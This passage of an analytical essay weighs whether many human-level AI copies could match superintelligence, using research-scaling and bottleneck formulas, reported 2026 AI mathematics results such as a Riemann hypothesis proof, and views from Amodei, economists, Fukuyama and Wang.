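research speed = speed per worker × (number of workers)^λ

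where the exponent λ (lambda) measures how well workers add up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0, extra researchers add nothing. Values in between allow for duplicated work and for the time that people spend keeping one another informed. Economists use a similar exponent in models of growth, and call the loss from duplicated research "stepping on toes".

Suppose a field has 10,000 human researchers, and a million AI copies are each as able as one of them and ten times as fast. The copies' speed makes their progress ten times as fast, whatever the value of λ. Outnumbering the people by 100 to one multiplies it by a further 100^λ.

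| λ | Gain from numbers alone | Gain from numbers and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | about 2.5 times | about 25 times |
| 0 | none | 10 times |

In a year, the copies would do a century of the field's work at λ = 0.5 and about 25 years' worth at λ = 0.2. Both gains are very large, but adding more copies soon becomes an inefficient way to go faster. Another tenfold speedup would take 100 times as many copies at λ = 0.5 and 100,000 times as many at λ = 0.2.

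Nobody knows the right value for AI agents. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes, in which case many of them would add little. But the copies need not stay identical. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could train one copy into a specialist through many simulated lifetimes of experience, then copy that specialist as many times as the work required.

The formula is awkward for anyone who contrasts copies with superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues' strict bar for superintelligence is to beat ten years of work by, say, 20,000 experts in about one year. A million copies of an expert, running at ten times human speed, would each do ten years of work in one year. They would also outnumber the experts by 50 to one, so they would get about twice as far at λ = 0.2 and about seven times as far at λ = 0.5. If the formula holds across virtually all fields, the copies together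 are a superintelligence, even though no single copy is cleverer than a human expert.

It does not hold for problems that need an idea most workers will never have, because it assumes that every competent worker can add to progress. Suppose that each copy has an independent chance p of finding the idea. The chance that at least one of N copies finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, a million copies have about a 63% chance. If p is zero, more copies or faster ones make no difference, and only a more capable mind will help. The argument for superintelligence depends on there being problems for which p is zero.

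Large numbers of copies also help only if somebody can recognise the right idea among a million wrong ones. This is unusually easy in mathematics, whereas no comparable program exists for checking a proposed cure. The problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open questions, for example, come with programs that check any proposed answer, so a developer can let thousands of copies guess and keep the guess that passes.

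### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is also where AI has gone furthest beyond what people had achieved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI systems solved some of them alone, and people solved others with heavy use of AI.

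In terms of the formula, the rate rose from less than one problem a year to 64 a year, or roughly seventyfold. A million fast copies of an ordinary researcher would produce a gain of that size if λ were about 0.4. The count is therefore not enough to tell whether the new systems had better ideas than people or simply did more work. Finding out requires examining how they reached particular results.

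One explanation is that machines succeed by brute-force search. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that one of the company's models had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a single counterexample. The conjecture is a claim about when certain functions made of polynomials can be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says that the disproof "tells us essentially nothing", because there are a great many polynomials and machines are good at checking them.

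Blumberg's explanation does not extend to most of the later results. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems on 6 October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted only 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. djbinder found a similar share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly lower than the share among human results of the past decade. A general proof can also come from a long search, but not from a search through polynomials.

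### How much work the results took

The amount of computing behind the results varied widely. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reports that OpenAI said about 10,000 agents had worked together for 88 hours on a form of the Navier–Stokes problem. If they all ran throughout, that is about a century of work for a single agent, and the group looks like a small version of a country of geniuses. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* puts the company's spending on computing for the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, in the millions of dollars.

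The October results look different. They settled questions on which experts had spent careers, yet each used, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary computing with a model that the public can buy. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000, and note that such a budget rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi adds that one model did all the work, mostly from a single prompt that told it to solve the problem even if it was "open".

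OpenAI still relied on quantity in another way, since it tried about 4,000 problems to solve 372, and for 27% of those it had only special cases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not release data on the failures. Those data would help test the argument. If the model made no progress on certain problems, however often it tried, they might be ones that more copies could not solve. If it solved more of them each time OpenAI increased the budget, they had only needed a larger budget.

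Left to Solve, a project that began on 26 November, gives a rough idea of what large numbers of ordinary AI agents can do. An engineering student in France built the website, where volunteers lend their AI subscriptions to work on open problems. Within days, hundreds of agents had reported 2,616 solutions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Many of the problems came from an online encyclopedia of number sequences rather than from the list of famous questions, and some agents had proved a statement that someone had copied incorrectly. The comparison with OpenAI's unreleased model is loose because the volunteers worked on different problems, but it suggests that a large number of weaker agents mostly adds minor results.

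### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that, in effect, the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The work had taken about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

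*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length a note in which Alpöge described who did what. The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's method depends on how many times over a function equals zero at the same point, which mathematicians test by differentiating. Nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the method did not carry over to them.

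Alpöge's plan was to combine two different ideas that he and Claude had explored in a toy version of the problem. He guided the work to a full-scale setting where the same tricks might apply, and where a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace the missing derivatives. Claude supplied the chain's length, which should be √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge says this was one of tens of examples that astonished him, and that Claude "far outpaced me" towards the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

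A human therefore chose the direction, and the machine took it further than he could follow at the time. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* calls this "centaur science", in which people and machines together make discoveries that neither could make alone. An earlier attempt gives that description some support. In August an Anthropic employee with no special training in mathematics told a model to try to prove the hypothesis. RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* reports that the model ran for a day and a half, used 60 subagents and tried 650 ideas. The model improved a long-standing related result but did not find a proof.

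Alpöge's guidance may have supplied the missing quality, but the two attempts differed in other ways too. The second lasted much longer, and Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind it begins with a result that OpenAI released in October. His account of who had which idea also does not include how many failed attempts came before each idea.

It is also unclear whether the problem was ever beyond people. According to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026), Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that he did not think any human had come close to finding this proof, but he expected simpler ones to exist. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes how another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had meanwhile written more than 900 pages of a different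 proof without AI. His draft still has gaps, but if he or someone else can fill them, the problem was within human reach.

Experts could not tell in advance how much ability the problem needed. In October Terence Tao, whom many regard as the best living mathematician, guessed that a proof might come in about 2050 and would need a new kind of AI. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports his estimate, which was off by about 24 years. Anyone who now claims that a given problem in medicine or energy is beyond human-level AI is making the same sort of judgement, usually with less knowledge of the problem than Tao had of this one.

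### Quality and quantity in the evidence

GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* notes that many of the October proofs joined ideas from distant branches of mathematics, with a range of knowledge that no single person has. Roman Sauer gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different field, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. He called those solutions "deeply creative".

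Breadth of this sort does not fit the contrast between better minds and more minds. The profession as a whole already knew the necessary techniques, but a thousand specialists who know one technique each may never notice that two of them can be combined, and hiring another thousand would not help much. One system that knows all the techniques can notice the combination, and so can find proofs that good mathematicians had missed without being a deeper thinker than they are. This counts heavily against the premise that human-level AI adds only labour, because any such system would probably have read as widely as today's models have.

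There is good evidence that ability matters too. Leech and colleagues recall that five years ago every AI system struggled with simple primary school word problems. A million copies of one such system would not have proved the Riemann hypothesis. By the summer of 2026, Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, rated the best models as at least equal in his area to "a solid and indefatigable PhD student", in a post quoted in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The great results followed within months. Improvement in the models seems to explain this better than an increase in their number. Still, the systems of 2021 were far below human level in mathematics, so their failure does not show that human-level ability is not enough.

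Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from the Riemann proof. People had named the Riemann hypothesis years in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, so nobody can accuse the laboratories of choosing the target afterwards. With earlier results, sceptics could say that AI was solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test. That is a fair inference, but the methods may not extend to many of the goals on Wu's list, which have no quick test.

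None of the systems behind these results was a superintelligence in the strict sense. They were superhuman at finding proofs but still worse than most adults at some easy visual tasks. So at least some problems that had defeated people for generations did not need superintelligence. A defender of Son and Wu can answer that the systems were well past human level in mathematics, the ability that counted, and that the argument predicts this. Both points are right. Together they suggest the weaker claim that a hard problem may need AI that is better than people at the skills the problem demands, but not necessarily at everything.

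Mathematics is a favorable test of the argument, however. Wu expects it to be one of the first fields where AI advances, because people have already written down its raw material. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas or leave that job to AI as well. AI has so far had less success in physics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and failed to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is at least 20 times what a typical October proof needed, by Leech and colleagues' estimate. The failure could mean that the problem requires an idea beyond the model's reach, or only that 400 million tokens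 were too few. It could also mean that no amount of thought will be enough, because physicists need an experiment to choose between the theories they can already write down.

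## How far greater intelligence pays, and what limits it

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also uses the shortage of experiments in physics as an example. He doubts that superintelligence would make particle physicists drastically more successful, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. His example counts against the premise that much more capable AI would solve the problems people have been unable to solve. Even if superintelligence is possible and safe, it could disappoint on problems where most of the work is something other than thinking.

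### Marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and on what timescale.

He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, especially if they could direct work in the world as well as analyse it. So he does not believe that data and institutions already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. But he also thinks superior intelligence would not solve every scientific and engineering problem within days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run.

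The answer for any given task then depends on what else the task needs. Amodei lists five limiting factors.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's examples |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones |
| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without more results from accelerators |
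| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will move under one another's gravity |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and fears held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip has room for only so many reliable transistors |

The three-body problem shows how steeply returns can fall. In a chaotic system, any error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days, and the next ten days require another thousandfold improvement.

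Amodei expects AI to run into several of the other limits constantly at first and then increasingly find ways around them, though not around physical laws. A very capable AI might devise cell tests that replace experiments on live animals, design instruments that collect the missing data, or help reform the way regulators run clinical trials. How much AI could achieve in a decade therefore depends on how quickly it can get around these limits.

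### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei's most detailed estimate is about biology, a field he has worked in. He thinks biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. In his view, these discoveries arguably account for more than half of all progress in the field. He argues that if AI could make them much faster, most of the rest of medicine would follow.

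He gives three reasons to think that intelligence is what limits the number of these discoveries. A tiny group of researchers makes them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. And many began as small projects that nobody thought promising, so money was probably not the main constraint.

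From this, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make the discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years' worth could happen in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years' worth in 5 to 10. The two views are compatible because five experiments that each take a year and depend on the one before need five years however clever the experimenter is, but a thousand such series can run at the same time.

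Amodei argues that clinical trials, an apparent obstacle to this timetable, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A trial needs many patients to detect a few extra months of survival. That number falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. A treatment for ageing would be harder to test quickly because its effects take decades to appear.

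Amodei's evidence is suggestive at best. The same people may make many of the discoveries because early success brought them money, equipment and good students. Hindsight also makes the delay in adapting CRISPR to other uses look longer than it was, because biologists first had to find out by experiment what it did in bacteria. Amodei himself calls the figure a guess.

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for 5 to 10 years, when it might by then be far beyond them. Amodei addresses this in a footnote. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than one might imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish and other factors become more important. This well-known optimistic account of AI in science therefore gives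 limited support to the pursuit of superintelligence, since in Amodei's view much of the benefit would come from the first improvements beyond the best human experts.

### Limits from physics, mathematics and ignorance

Genewein and colleagues list six limits that would apply to any superintelligence, two of which resemble Amodei's. The first is physics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information and limits how much information a finite space can hold. The second is time, because any experiment that a computer cannot simulate precisely enough has to run in real time, including experiments on weather, organisms, economies and societies.

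A third limit is that building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible. The fourth is ignorance. Every instrument has finite precision, so even a perfect reasoner would start from an incomplete picture of the world, which would limit how well it could predict and control it.

The remaining two limits come from mathematics. Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the work seems to grow so fast that no realistic computer could handle the large cases. Logic sets stricter limits. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove, and Turing proved that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop.

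These limits are real but rule out little. Results in complexity theory usually concern the worst case, and an approximate answer is often good enough in practice. Some supposed limits are only conjectures. Many computer scientists assumed that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, until AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found faster methods in October 2026. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

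Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list does not determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Today's laboratories are nowhere near the maximum density of information. Within a human lifetime, the ordinary limits of waiting for results and building equipment are the most likely to matter.

### Weak links and a worked example

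Economists who study whole economies reach similar conclusions. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth depends less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. The fastest computers of 2016 performed about 100 billion times as many operations per second as those of the Second World War, while power stations improved only modestly over the same period, partly because thermodynamics limits how much heat an engine can turn into work. Economic growth did not accelerate despite the gain in computing.

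A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let

Y = 1 / (a/A + (1 − a)/B)

where Y is output, A is intelligence, B is the productivity of everything else, and a is the share of the work that thinking makes up at the start. A and B both begin at 1, which makes Y equal to 1 as well.

If a research project takes ten years, with three spent thinking and seven spent building, testing and waiting, then a is 0.3. A tenfold rise in intelligence cuts the thinking to less than four months and the whole project to 7.3 years. With unlimited intelligence, the thinking takes no time, but the project still takes seven years. So however large A becomes, output per year can't rise above 1/(1 − a), or 1.43 times its original level. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster component can speed up a whole machine.

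If thinking is a small share of the economy (a), greater intelligence can enlarge the economy only slightly. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good software would make the country only about 2% richer if nothing else changed (a = 0.02). But thinking may be a much larger share of the economy than software. At the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, about 60% of American workers could do their jobs remotely, which is a rough sign of how much work requires no physical presence. If a is 0.6, the ceiling is 2.5 times current output.

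The formula also implicitly assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3. That value makes inputs harder to replace and lowers the ceiling in the ten-year example from 1.43 to about 1.17. A value of 0.75 would raise the ceiling to about 2.9. Nobody has measured the elasticity for a superintelligence.

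Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, if machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well and people did the other 5% as before, output would rise about 3.6 times. Output would rise further if the people whose tasks had disappeared moved to the remaining ones, but it would still be finite. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building.

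They also simulate the future under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be without acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person. Under the same theory of weak links, the effect can therefore be small or explosive, depending on how fast machines improve and whether they can eventually do everything.

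In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that arms, excavators and classrooms act on the world, while intelligence makes that action less wasteful. More intelligence therefore stops helping once the waste is gone. For example, a meal needs a cook as well as a recipe, and no recipe yet discovered makes food dramatically more enjoyable than the good ones people already have.

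Output levels off this way only if intelligence and physical work are complements, meaning that each needs the other. If they are substitutes, meaning that enough of one can replace the other, the ceiling disappears. With a at 0.3, a hundredfold rise in intelligence multiplies output by 13.7 if the elasticity is 2, but by 1.42 if it is 0.5. Kording, who studies neuroscience and AI, and Marinescu, an economist, think much of the disagreement between their fields comes from assuming different values for this elasticity.

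A video call can replace a business trip, and a good simulation can replace some wind tunnel tests, but a hip replacement can't be done by video call. How far such substitution can go surely differs between tasks, and it can change as technology does.

### How the ceiling can rise

So far B has stayed fixed, but a superintelligence would probably raise it by designing better robots, cheaper instruments and experiments that yield more information per trial. Suppose, for illustration, that B rises with the square root of A. A hundredfold gain in intelligence would then make everything else ten times as productive.

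| Intelligence (A) | Output if B stays at 1 | Output if B = √A | Output if B = √A but cannot pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 13.7 | 6.99 |
| Unlimited | 1.43 | No ceiling | 7.14 |

Aghion and colleagues model productivity separately for cognitive and physical tasks. In their model, an explosion in intelligence produces an explosion in output if better thinking keeps speeding up innovation in physical tasks, but not if natural laws set a firm maximum for physical productivity. The benefit of very great intelligence thus depends mostly on how far physical productivity can rise, which no test of an AI's reasoning can measure.

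If thinking takes three-tenths of the time in biology, the formula implies that Amodei's tenfold speedup requires the building, testing and waiting to go at least seven times as fast, even with unlimited intelligence. If that part cannot go any faster, a tenfold speedup is possible only if thinking already takes at least nine-tenths of the time. Amodei in effect assumes that the building, testing and waiting will speed up, because he expects AI to run many experiments at once and to invent new methods.

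The share a can also grow, as machines take over tasks that only people could do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. (They used ChatGPT to count the automated tasks, a measurement they call "heroic".) This suggests that a superintelligence would contribute much more by doing new kinds of work than by getting better at what AI already does well.

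Several critics think the weak-link models underrate the gains from greater intelligence. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads each new idea over all tasks, whereas firms have good reason to aim their research at their bottlenecks. AI might also provide a growing supply of digital workers, so that slow-growing human labour would no longer be the main constraint. And AI could change the process of discovery itself, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better hypotheses. A model calibrated on the past 70 years cannot include a change that began in the past five. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

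In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, answers that people still have to decide which hypothesis a fast machine should test, and that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. Jones helped write all three weak-link papers discussed here, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. None of his critics denies that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree with him about how long the bottlenecks would last once firms had cheap intelligence to direct at them.

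Even if machines do everything, returns could also fall because new ideas may become harder to find. Part of the difficulty is that researchers must learn more and more before they reach the frontier, and an AI that can absorb a whole field might escape this. But if the easy discoveries are already gone, AI may help researchers search without changing what is left to find, as Aghion and colleagues point out.

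Kording and Marinescu cite estimates that the productivity of research falls by 8 to 10% a year. At 9%, the world has to increase its research effort by about 10% a year to keep progress steady. AI could increase that effort much faster for a while. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a race between acceleration and diminishing returns. They warn that it is very hard to tell early on which will win, because both can change speed later.

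### Evidence from laboratories and the economy

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

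The formula predicts this when A rises and B does not. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, described the same problem a year earlier in *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025). In her view, the constraint was moving from running experiments to choosing them, because AI can generate thousands of ideas, more than a laboratory can test.

However, choosing which ideas to test also takes intelligence. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes that an AI should weigh how plausible each idea is, what resources testing it would take and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Imagine a laboratory with 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are right, and time to test 50. If it picks at random, it will find about one of the right ideas. If an AI can rank the ideas well enough to put ten of the right ones among the first 50, the laboratory will make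 ten times as many discoveries with the same staff and equipment. More intelligence can therefore still be useful when there is a backlog of untested hypotheses. The backlog may mean that AI has so far improved faster at producing ideas than at judging them.

The survey is also limited as evidence about superintelligence because it records what scientists believe about their own time and covers tools that assist people in laboratories designed for people. A growing backlog could also consist largely of ideas that were never worth testing. Still, the survey makes it less plausible that making ideas easier to generate will by itself transform a field within a year or two.

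Figures for the whole economy are even harder to interpret. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, even though AI had become far more capable in that time. This counts against the expectation that better models would raise output almost at once.

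But AI could still be having a substantial effect. If it made people twice as fast at a tenth of all work, the formula gives a rise in output of about 5%. Over five years that is about one percentage point a year, which ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide. A proof of a famous theorem adds nothing to measured output per hour. Firms also need time to reorganise, and the AI they use is not a superintelligence under the strict definition. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the gains are permanently limited or only delayed.

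Kording and Marinescu note that computers and telecommunications added no more than about one percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, while the cost of computing collapsed. This is a good longer-run example of a vast increase in one input producing a modest result. But the machines of that period could do only a narrow range of mental tasks, so the example is more relevant to a low value of a than to a superintelligence that could do nearly all of them.

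Their evidence from individual people is weaker. Among the highest earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises, and two future Nobel laureates failed to qualify for a famous study of gifted children because their IQ scores were too low. But pay is a poor measure of discovery, and the difference between two clever children is tiny compared with that between a person and a superintelligence. Neither finding shows at what point beyond the human range greater intelligence would stop bringing benefits.

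A better test would follow laboratories that let AI choose, design and run their experiments, and compare how many reliable results they and similar laboratories produced per year. This would measure the effect of AI on B, which neither the survey nor the national figures isolate.

### Problems that people already know how to solve

Greater intelligence may not be enough to solve problems whose solutions are already known. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls an AI engineer who predicted that AGI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama objects that everybody already knows what a good municipal water system looks like. Cities struggle to build one because residents do not want to pay higher charges, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers do not want their streets dug up, and,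 in many poor countries, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still be unable to overcome them.

The example fits Amodei's list, which includes constraints from humans. He also assumes that an aligned AI would respect laws and people's wishes, so it could not force a water system on a city. But it might change the dispute by inventing a purifier cheap enough for every household, which would need no new pipes and no agreement from the finance minister, although the gangs might object to that too. Technology can get around some political conflicts in this way, but others are about who gets what, and even a cleverer plan would leave some people worse off.

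Fukuyama is less convincing about making physical products. He argues that designers have always had to try, fail and modify, and that no superintelligence will be able to simulate how material objects behave in the real world. But AlphaFold, which he praises, already predicts protein structures that researchers used to work out by slow laboratory methods. A simulation also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If it eliminates 15 of the 20 prototypes a new product normally takes, the work goes about four times as fast.

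Fukuyama's third objection is that America, China and Europe would soon run out of land, water and energy if their economies grew by 10% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in about seven years and is more than 100 times as large after 50. The objection holds only if each unit of output keeps using as much of these resources as it does now, and better medicine or software need not use as much. Fukuyama expects huge productivity gains from AI and doubts only that they will amount to explosive growth, so his essay is compatible with much of what Amodei predicts.

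*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter from Stellenbosch University, argues that intelligence does not fall on a single line from less to more, because animals such as bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their own lives. Extra ability can even be a burden if it uses more energy or produces too much information for its owner to sift. Anyone who hopes that a superintelligence will end poverty should therefore first ask which of its abilities would do so.

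The chapter then argues that a machine with the greatest possible intelligence of every kind might solve any soluble problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it could take far too long to compute its answers. A more limited machine is more likely, but it may lack the abilities that the hardest problems need. Solving many of those problems, including climate change, also requires large numbers of people to act against their short-term interests. The chapter concludes that there is no good reason to accept large risks now, such as the extra emissions from data centres, in the hope that superintelligence will make up for them later.

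The dilemma leaves out a large middle ground. Genewein and colleagues' strict definition requires a system to outperform large groups of experts, which is far short of the greatest possible intelligence. An AI can also be useful long before it has every ability, as the mathematical results of 2026 show. Some of what the chapter says about the weaknesses of language models is now out of date.

The chapter's point about cooperation has held up better. A brilliant proposal doesn't solve a problem if the solution depends on many self-interested parties agreeing to it. Greater intelligence may still help indirectly, for example by developing a clean technology that is cheaper than the dirty one, so that those parties profit from switching. But whether such a technology is feasible has to be shown case by case, and the chapter is justified in not assuming it.

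### Wang's claim about the remaining gaps

On 22 November 2026, soon after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, argued that AI no longer lacks intelligence. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that models still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to greatly surpass people in every field. By "plumbing" he seems to mean the software, tools and access that connect a model to real work. Wang concluded that AI would probably become the largest contributor to progress in nearly every field and vastly outperform the best humans.

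Wang bases his reasoning on what happened after December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest problems in a leading American mathematics competition for schools. He thinks these problems demand more intellect than most engineers or business people need in their daily work, yet o3 could not do those people's jobs because it lacked specialist knowledge, context and the ability to carry out practical work. Over the next two years developers worked on these gaps, and models became much better at programming and cybersecurity. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a similar moment for research, the same kind of engineering should turn mathematical ability into progress elsewhere.

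Taken literally, though, the claim weakens the argument for superintelligence. If we no longer lack intelligence, A is already high, and raising it further will bring little. The gains would come from raising B, by giving existing models better data, tools and laboratories. This is close to Fukuyama's position, although Wang draws the opposite conclusion about how much will change. It also fits a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg that Wang endorsed the next day. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Zuckerberg wants all AI laboratories to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people rather than to AI that improves itself.

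Wang can reply that know-how and plumbing are products of intelligence, so a capable enough AI would acquire the first and build the second. That is plausible, because a model can learn from documents and practice, and can write the software it needs. The reply is less convincing for experiments, because an AI can plan a better one but must still wait for the cells to grow before it can read the result. Wang's precedent is also weakest here, since in programming and cybersecurity, his main examples of progress after 2024, a model can test its work on a computer within seconds.

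He also assumes that a mind able to handle the hardest problem can handle all the easier ones. He says AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be able to automate it. The Stellenbosch chapter gives a reason for caution, because a field can be easier in one respect and harder in another. A mathematician works with exact definitions and can use a proof checker to find out for certain whether a proof is correct, while a biologist has to decide whether a noisy result means anything.

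Wang compares designing the atomic bomb to a homework problem next to the Riemann hypothesis. He may be right about the intellectual difficulty, but most of the money for the bomb went on the plants that produced its uranium and plutonium, and a cleverer team of physicists would still have had to wait for those plants.

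## Cheap energy as a test of the argument

Very cheap energy is one of the benefits that supporters of superintelligence promise most often, and it is on Eddie Wu's list of problems for superintelligence. It tests the argument better than a treatment for ageing would, because engineers know what the parts of a power station cost. One can therefore work out which parts would have to get cheaper, and whether that would take more than human ability.

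### Altman and Pueyo on abundance

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He considers them the two main limits on human progress, and thinks that with an abundance of both and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

Altman does not explain in detail where the energy would come from. The closest his essay comes to a mechanism is a workforce of robots. People would make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. Miners, drivers and factory workers already do these jobs with human intelligence, so his route to abundance would work with human-level AI, provided it could control a capable enough body.

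Altman also expects the cost of intelligence to fall to nearly the cost of electricity once machines build the data centres. It is still far above that. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts. If one costs $30,000 and lasts four years, the chip costs about 86 cents an hour and its electricity, at 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 4 cents. Free electricity would hardly change the price of AI until chips became much cheaper too.

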